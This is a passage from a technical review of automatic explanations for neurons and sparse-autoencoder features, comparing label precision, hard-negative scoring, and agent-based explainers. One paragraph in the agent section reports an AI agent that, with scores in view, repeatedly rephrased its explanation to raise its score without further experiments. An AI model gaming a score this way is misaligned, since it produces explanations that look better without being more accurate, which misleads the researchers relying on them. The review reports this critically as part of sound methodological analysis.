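The minivan example suggests that automatic labels tend to be too broad, but in the crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods based on language models produce labels that are too specific. They were somewhat surprised that two such methods, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones, and they offer two reasons. One is that these methods use only inputs with high activations, so their labels leave out weaker responses. The other is that their quality varies more from neuron to neuron. MAIA's label "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best of the five for one ResNet-50 neuron, but for other neurons MAIA missed the concept completely.

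Zaigrajew and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about Describe-and-Dissect. They say its cropped images are often hard to interpret, which leads to overly broad labels such as "various perched creatures". Both teams could be right about different neurons, but neither counted how often each error occurred, and their scores don't show which one did. For a unit that either fires or doesn't, a correlation of 0.12 could come from perfect precision and a recall of 0.014, or the reverse.

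Oikarinen and colleagues also think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method in the human study designed to fit the whole range of activations. That is plausible but incomplete, because Clustered Compositional Explanations also covers the whole range, and its scores in the automatic tests were among the lowest, at 0.05 to 0.15. The team attributes those scores to the method's list of concepts, which lacks most animal species. A method apparently needs both to account for weak activations and to have a list that includes the concepts the units respond to.

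None of these studies looked separately at units that distinguish similar classes, and their averages provide almost no information about such units. Suppose that 5 of the 100 ViT-B/16 neurons distinguished similar classes, and that a method gave them broad labels that scored 0.22 instead of precise ones that scored 0.5. The average would fall by 0.014, which is less than the standard error of 0.021 for Linear Explanations on the 100 neurons, so the study couldn't have detected the difference.

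Someone could choose a cutoff for firing and use the crowd study's existing ratings to estimate precision and recall for each method. This would show whether MAIA's labels are too narrow on average. For individual fine-grained units, the estimates of precision would be poor, because the 180 images for each label would include only a handful from similar classes.

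## Do comparisons with similar cases, or experiments by an agent, make explanations more precise?

Most published scores don't measure well how accurately explanations describe fine-grained units, because few test inputs come from similar classes. Some researchers have therefore collected hard negatives, either to score explanations or to write better ones. Others have built agents that can create their own hard negatives. Hard negatives clearly make scoring stricter, but there is much less evidence that either approach produces better explanations.

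### Separating a feature from its neighbours

If two units fire on different inputs but get the same label, the label must be wrong for at least one of them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, uses the term *descriptive collision* for several SAE features that share one explanation. He proposes a *discrimination score* that would expose such labels:

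1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. For a feature *f*, find the *k* features whose activating texts overlap most with its own. The overlap is the number of texts that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each of these neighbours *g*, draw pairs of texts. One text, *t*⁺, activates *f* but not *g*. The other, *t*⁻, activates *g* but not *f*.
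4. Give a judge the explanation *E* and have it rate how likely each text is to activate the feature described.

The score is the share of pairs in which *t*⁺ gets the higher rating, averaged over the neighbours:

*S*(*f*, *E*) = (1/*k*) Σ_g P[ *J*(*t*⁺, *E*) > *J*(*t*⁻, *E*) ]

Here *J* is the judge's rating. Suppose the minivan unit has a neighbour that fires on station wagons. With the label "minivans", a good judge rates every minivan above every station wagon, so the score is 1. With the label "vehicles", the judge has no reason to rate either kind of car higher, so the score is about 0.5.

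A label that is too narrow can still score well. A judge with the label "red minivans" would probably rate a white minivan above a white station wagon, because the minivan is closer to the description. The judge has to give graded ratings because the formula counts a tie as a failure. A judge that answered only yes or no would say yes to both cars for the label "vehicles", so that label would score 0 instead of 0.5.

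McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That estimate seems too high, because 32 pairs contain 64 texts and EleutherAI's first detection test already used 70.

The choice of neighbours is a more serious problem. A unit that fires only on minivans and one that fires only on station wagons never fire on the same picture, so their overlap is zero and neither would count as the other's neighbour. A unit that fires on all vehicles does overlap with the minivan unit, but every picture that activates the minivan unit also activates the vehicle unit, so there are no pairs to draw. Real units have messier boundaries, and one text can mention several things, so some overlap usually exists. For fine-grained units, though, it would be safer to choose neighbours by their decoder directions or by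 the meaning of their texts. McCann mentions similar alternatives and guesses that the choice would not change the ranking of explanations much, but he hasn't checked this or run the discrimination score on any feature yet.

### How often features share a label

What McCann did measure is how often labels repeat in a public collection of SAE features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts labelled these features by hand for an earlier project. The 722 features share only 235 different labels, and 593 of them (82.1 per cent) have the same label as at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covers 101 features. (The two sets he lists add up to 747 features, and the single duplicate he mentions doesn't explain the difference.)

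He also calculates how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Picking one of *N* features at random involves log₂ *N* bits of uncertainty, here 9.5. If *n* features share a label, knowing the label leaves log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty. The average over all the features is 2.85 bits, about the same as guessing among seven features.

These are large numbers, but they are weaker evidence about automatic labels than they seem.

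Human experts wrote the labels, which average three words. McCann expects automatic labels to coincide even more often, because explainers see fewer activations than the experts did. But explainers often write whole sentences, which rarely match word for word, so the count of identical labels could fall sharply for automatic explanations without any gain in precision. The experts also recorded details in separate notes that they left out of the labels, such as that some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra or in scientific writing.

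The collection is also not a random sample. Its fifteen most common labels cover 326 features, and all except "she" and "he" concern singular and plural forms. A project that studies grammar will collect many features that respond to plural nouns. McCann says labels repeat more in the Gemma part largely because more of its features come from the same conceptual area.

Features in different layers can correctly share a label. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. A network may pass the information that a noun is plural from one layer to the next, so "plural nouns" could be right in each layer. Readers can tell such features apart by their layer numbers. This doesn't explain all the repeats, since all ten features labelled "she" come from the same part of the same layer.

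McCann also gives a short proof that detection scores can't reveal collisions. Two features that fire on exactly the same texts in a test and have the same explanation must get the same score. The proof is correct, but no description of inputs could separate two such features, so giving them the same explanation is not an error. The discrimination score couldn't separate them either, because there would be no pairs to draw.

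McCann concedes that exact equality is a strong assumption, but argues that features with the same label tend to fire on similar texts and so should have similar scores. But similar scores are a problem only if they are high. Suppose a minivan unit and a station wagon unit are both labelled "cars", and each label has an intersection over union of only 0.1 on the imagined set of 50,000 images. The scores are equal, and both correctly show that the label is bad. Detection with random negatives would give both labels nearly perfect scores, so the problem is the choice of negatives.

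His alternative, which takes less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would divide the score of the label "plural nouns" by 101, even for features it describes perfectly. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to make each label unique.

### Scores fall with harder negatives

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) mainly studies how a single dominant direction in a language model's activations distorts common measures of SAE quality, but its appendix includes a test close to the discrimination score. To check whether their correction for this distortion also affects explanations, Delisle and Tan had two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, describe features from eight other language models. Each explainer received up to ten top-activating texts and five from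 each quarter of the feature's range of activations, and wrote a one-sentence description.

The other model then judged the explanation on up to 50 activating texts and 50 inactive ones. The inactive texts were random in one version of the test, while in the harder version they activated a feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature under test. The score is AUC, which the paper calls AUROC. The table gives averages for 100 random features from the standard SAE of each of the eight models.

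| Explainer and judge | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral judges | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen judges | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The score fell for every model in both directions. Guessing would score 0.5, so the harder negatives cut the explanations' lead over guessing by 30 to 39 per cent. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with their correction, the averages on harder negatives stayed at 0.68.

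This is some of the best direct evidence that ordinary explanations miss distinctions between similar features. The explainers had texts from the whole range of activations, so the drop can't be due to their having only top examples. But it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from poor explanations, because a judge could misapply a correct description to a difficult text. Features with similar decoder directions also may not respond to similar texts, so some of the negatives meant to be harder were probably easy.

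For the minivan unit, the score of the label "vehicles" would fall further, to the level of guessing if all the negatives were other vehicles. A drop from 0.79 to 0.68 suggests that the average explanation captures part of the distinction, or that only some of the features have close neighbours.

### Giving the explainer close negatives

Researchers can also use hard negatives when writing an explanation. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that explanations of SAE features are too broad and overlook polysemanticity. They search for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it. For the "stop" feature, a sentence about a bus stop would qualify.

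They combine this with two changes to the explainer. It divides each explanation into separate components, which suits a unit that fires on several kinds of input. It also refines explanations iteratively along the branches of a tree.

Ma and colleagues report that the component format and the tree-based explainer improve explanation quality, but they credit the close negatives with exposing biases in existing methods. The paper therefore supports using close negatives to test explanations, but it is less clear how much they would improve the labels of an otherwise unchanged explainer. Testing this would require giving the same explainer the same activating texts twice, once with random negatives and once with close ones, and scoring both explanations on a third set of texts.

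Close negatives can also reveal that a feature responds to a cue. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that seem to fire when a language model reasons. Researchers usually find these features by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't, but the two groups also differ in wording. A feature that fires on the word "therefore" would be active in most chains of reasoning and look like a reasoning feature, much as a unit that responds to high rooflines would look like a minivan unit.

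To test this, the team inserted tokens into texts and checked whether the features fired. They also had a language model write near misses, both texts without reasoning that activate the feature and texts with reasoning that don't. None of the features they examined was a genuine reasoning feature. "Reasoning" is an unusually abstract label, so it probably fails such tests more often than "minivans" would. But the features had been selected by comparing two groups, which shows that such a comparison isn't enough if the groups differ in several ways.

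### Choosing the level of detail

A label can also be too broad because the method has no finer words to choose from. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user supply the words. They build on Clustered Compositional Explanations, which search for a formula for each range of a unit's activation but need people to mark every concept in every image. La Rosa and Gilpin instead use a segmentation model to label each pixel with one concept from the user's list.

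The user can group the concepts into several lists, such as species, colours and body parts. The search can use one list at a time, or it can use all of them together and pick the level of detail that best matches the unit.

They tried this on 2,048 units of ResNet-50, trained to recognise species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. For comparison, they used a segmentation model limited to a fixed set of everyday concepts. The table shows averages for the strongest range of activations.

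| Concepts | Typical labels | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | "Bird", "animal" | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The user's lists | Species, colours, parts | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The labels from the fixed set are too broad. "Bird" covers most of the areas where a unit fires strongly, but the unit fires strongly on very little of what the label covers. With finer concepts, precision was four times as high and the overall match more than twice as good, but recall fell to 0.19, so the finer labels leave out about four fifths of the strong activations. Formulas contained at most three concepts, which is too few for a unit that responds to a dozen species. Precision would also be higher for the unit as a whole, because in these figures areas where it fires more weakly count against the label.

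The explanation of one unit depended on which lists of concepts the search used. Searching only species, colours and shapes gave certain species and coloured birds, while searching only body parts gave specific parts of those birds. The formula built from all the lists scored highest, but it was limited to three concepts and could not include everything that the separate searches found.

A hundred people also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. On precision, defined as having the right level of detail for the highlighted areas, the fixed set scored 3.22 and the user's lists 3.27. The fixed set scored higher on whether its concepts appeared in those areas (3.83 against 3.32). The user's lists, which had finer labels, had a large lead only on how relevant the concepts were to the task (4.30 against 2.59). The label "bird" is true of every picture shown, and La Rosa and Gilpin remark that people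 without expert knowledge find it hard to give it a low rating.

The method can use a fine distinction only if someone thinks to include it. The user can add a missing concept after looking at the results, and La Rosa and Gilpin show that this improved the match for a unit that responds to shop windows. Adding a wrong concept does little harm, because the search drops it if it matches less well. But each pixel gets only one concept per list, so "car" and "minivan" should go in separate lists. Otherwise the model could label each minivan with only one of them, even though both are correct.

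The segmentation model can also make mistakes. When La Rosa and Gilpin compared explanations based on its markings with those based on human markings, only 56 per cent of the concepts agreed in the strongest range. Some of the differences were in naming, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Explanations of neurons that tell similar categories apart need to avoid such near misses.

### An agent with tools for finding counterexamples

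An agent can look for the counterexamples that nobody thought to collect. Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) built one for SAE features and compared it with Delphi, the single-pass method, on the same features. They began by checking Delphi's explanations of the first 50 features from one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A good explanation had to cover most of the activations, take one or two sentences, survive edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. By these criteria, 19 explanations failed:

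- Seven had the wrong scope, usually because they were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of features that are better explained by their effect on the next word.
- Two were factually wrong. For example, one said "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were too long or unclear, including an 89-word explanation of a pattern that fits in 14 words.

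That is 38 per cent, but the figure depends on what an explanation is for. If an explanation only has to state which inputs make a feature fire, the second and fourth groups need not count, and nine of the 50 explanations fail. That is 18 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't report how many of the seven scope errors were too broad and how many too narrow.

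Their agent could look at examples from all levels of activation, write its own texts and see how strongly the feature fired on them. It could test a hypothesis in four ways:

- with texts that should activate the feature
- with texts that should not
- with matched pairs in which only the supposed cause differs
- with texts designed to break the current explanation

It could also raise or lower the feature's activation while the model generated text, to see how the output changed. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another agent for SAE features, similarly forms several explanations of a feature and designs experiments to test them.

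For some features, a hard negative or a competing hypothesis led to a more accurate explanation, as intended. One feature looked as if it might respond to the word "video", but it didn't activate on sentences the agent wrote about music videos, so the agent concluded that it responds to recorded evidence. Delphi had attributed another feature's activations to the word "on", but the agent found that it fires on nouns to do with television.

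The averages show no such gain. Parkhamchuk and Payne also had human interpretability researchers write explanations with the help of a public website where they could test texts and change activations. The table covers the 27 features with scores for all three explanations. The last column counts the features on which each method scored best.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
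|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

Delphi and the agent were each best on 13 features, so the 2.2-point difference between them means little. The experts' result is much more surprising.

The agent sometimes found a correct explanation halfway through and then made it worse. In one run, it tested four theories and then spent 45 attempts rephrasing its answer for a two per cent better score, without running more experiments. It had access to the scores while it worked, and over successive versions its explanations became more like Delphi's because Delphi's scored well. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

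The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so explaining a million features would cost at least $390,000, compared with the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for Delphi's explanations.

### A limit in the features, or in the judge?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest, on what they call weak evidence, that the features themselves limit how high the scores can go. If splitting, absorption and polysemanticity have left a feature with irregular boundaries, no short explanation can predict it well, even one from a better explainer.

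Part of the evidence for this idea comes from comparing features. The best of the three explanations averaged 91.6 per cent for the five features with the most concentrated activations, where a single token accounted for at least half of the total, and 76.7 per cent for the five most diffuse. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* also supports the idea, because it found many unreliable features without relying on a judge to apply an explanation.

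But a ceiling can't be the reason the experts did worse than Delphi, because all three methods explained the same features. The experts averaged only 70 per cent even on the five most concentrated features, which should be the easiest.

More likely, the judge couldn't apply careful wording, a problem Parkhamchuk and Payne describe themselves. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The experts wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their explanation scored 59 per cent. Every text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits theirs, which adds only two less common phrases. Even if the feature never fired on those phrases, a judge that applied the explanation correctly would lose very little by including them. Nearly all of the 38-point gap must therefore come from how the judge applied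 the explanations.

In another case, the experts' explanation scored 30.5 per cent, although it had held up when they tested it by hand. An explanation with no useful information should score about 50 per cent by chance, so a much lower score suggests that the judge was applying the explanation backwards, or to the wrong words.

The embedding scores support the same conclusion. Here the explanation serves as a search query, so no judge has to turn its qualifications into a yes or no. The experts' explanations scored within two points of those from the other methods. They would probably have scored lower if they had missed what the features respond to, though this score may be too coarse to distinguish the three methods.

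Both problems can exist at once. Diffuse features may be harder to explain, and the judge's scores may also fail to reflect any advantage of explaining them carefully. To separate the two, people could apply the experts' explanations to the same texts. If they did well, the problem would be the judge, and if they also did badly, it would be the explanations or the features.

Either way, this comparison can't settle whether agents make labels more precise. If the inactive texts are random, as in EleutherAI's standard detection test, an agent that correctly narrows a broad label barely improves its score. The study also covers only 27 features from one layer of one small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic explanations and judged all of them, and a stronger model might do both the tool use and the judging better.

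### A protocol for the minivan unit

Suppose the top-activating examples for a hidden unit in an image classifier are all minivans. The studies above suggest a way to check whether "minivans" is the right label.

The first step is to collect the thirteen sibling classes in ImageNet, which are nine other kinds of car, plus pickups, moving vans, police vans and recreational vehicles. The comparison should also include any other class on which the unit has a high average activation, because a network may treat things as similar that people wouldn't group together. This stage uses only training photographs, and the validation photographs are set aside. The network can process 200 photographs from each of the fourteen vehicle classes, or 2,800 in total, in little time. ImageNet already labels the class of each picture, so no judge is necessary.

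The next step is to divide the unit's positive activations into about five ranges and give the explainer several pictures from each, along with siblings on which the unit is silent. Top examples alone are a poor guide, since Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the weaker levels made up more than 98 per cent of activations and looked much noisier. EleutherAI reports that explanations separated activating from other texts with a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent, but that accuracy could fall below 40 per cent for less active features. Each picture should come with its activation and class name. A vision-language model that can't tell a minivan from a station wagon can still use the pattern if the captions name them.

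Several hypotheses will usually remain after this step, because minivans differ from sibling categories in more than one way. Editing one attribute at a time can distinguish between these hypotheses. The table shows what four hypotheses predict for edits to a photograph of a red minivan parked on a street.

| Edit | "Minivans" | "Red minivans" | "Vehicles with a long, high roof" | "Parked vehicles on a street" |
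|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint it blue | Fires | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Replace it with a red station wagon | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Replace it with a delivery van of the same height | Silent | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Crop the picture so that the roof is out of the frame | Fires | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Move it to an empty beach | Fires | Fires | Fires | Silent |

Each hypothesis predicts a different column, so the five edits together can tell them apart. (Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, use a similar idea for text, with pairs of contrasting stories about one subject, but they score a whole SAE instead of single explanations.)

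Each edit needs testing on several photographs, and a person should check the results. It also helps to have the editing model make a trivial change to some pictures, such as a different licence plate. If the activation drops then too, the unit is responding to traces of the editing. Activation in a real unit rarely falls to zero, so the size of the drop matters more than whether it reaches zero.

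The last step is to score the label on the validation photographs without changing its wording further. The photographs are 50 pictures of minivans and 650 from the thirteen sibling classes. The table shows the scores different labels would get if the unit fired only on minivans and a tenth of the minivans were red. "Vans" here covers minivans, moving vans and police vans. The last column replaces the siblings with 650 random pictures that don't show minivans.

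| Label | Recall | Precision among siblings | F1 among siblings | F1 with random negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Minivans" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Vans" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| "Cars" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| "Vehicles" | 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| "Red minivans" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The scores among siblings depend on which classes are included, so they are useful for comparing labels for one unit but not for comparing units. They also have a margin of error. If the unit fires on none of the 50 station wagons, it could still fire on up to about 6 per cent of station wagons in general.

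Labels made up of class names don't need a judge here either. A label such as "vehicles with a long, high roof" needs one, and the judge should first show that it can sort the sibling classes, whose names are known. Whoever writes the label should not see these scores until the wording is final. Otherwise an agent may keep rephrasing its label until the score rises, as the agent in the 27-feature study did.

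If several labels score badly, the unit may have no short label. For instance, it might fire strongly on minivans, half as strongly on moving vans and hardly at all on police vans. The explanation should then describe all three responses, and the researcher should score it by how well its predictions correlate with the unit's activations, instead of treating the unit as either firing or not.
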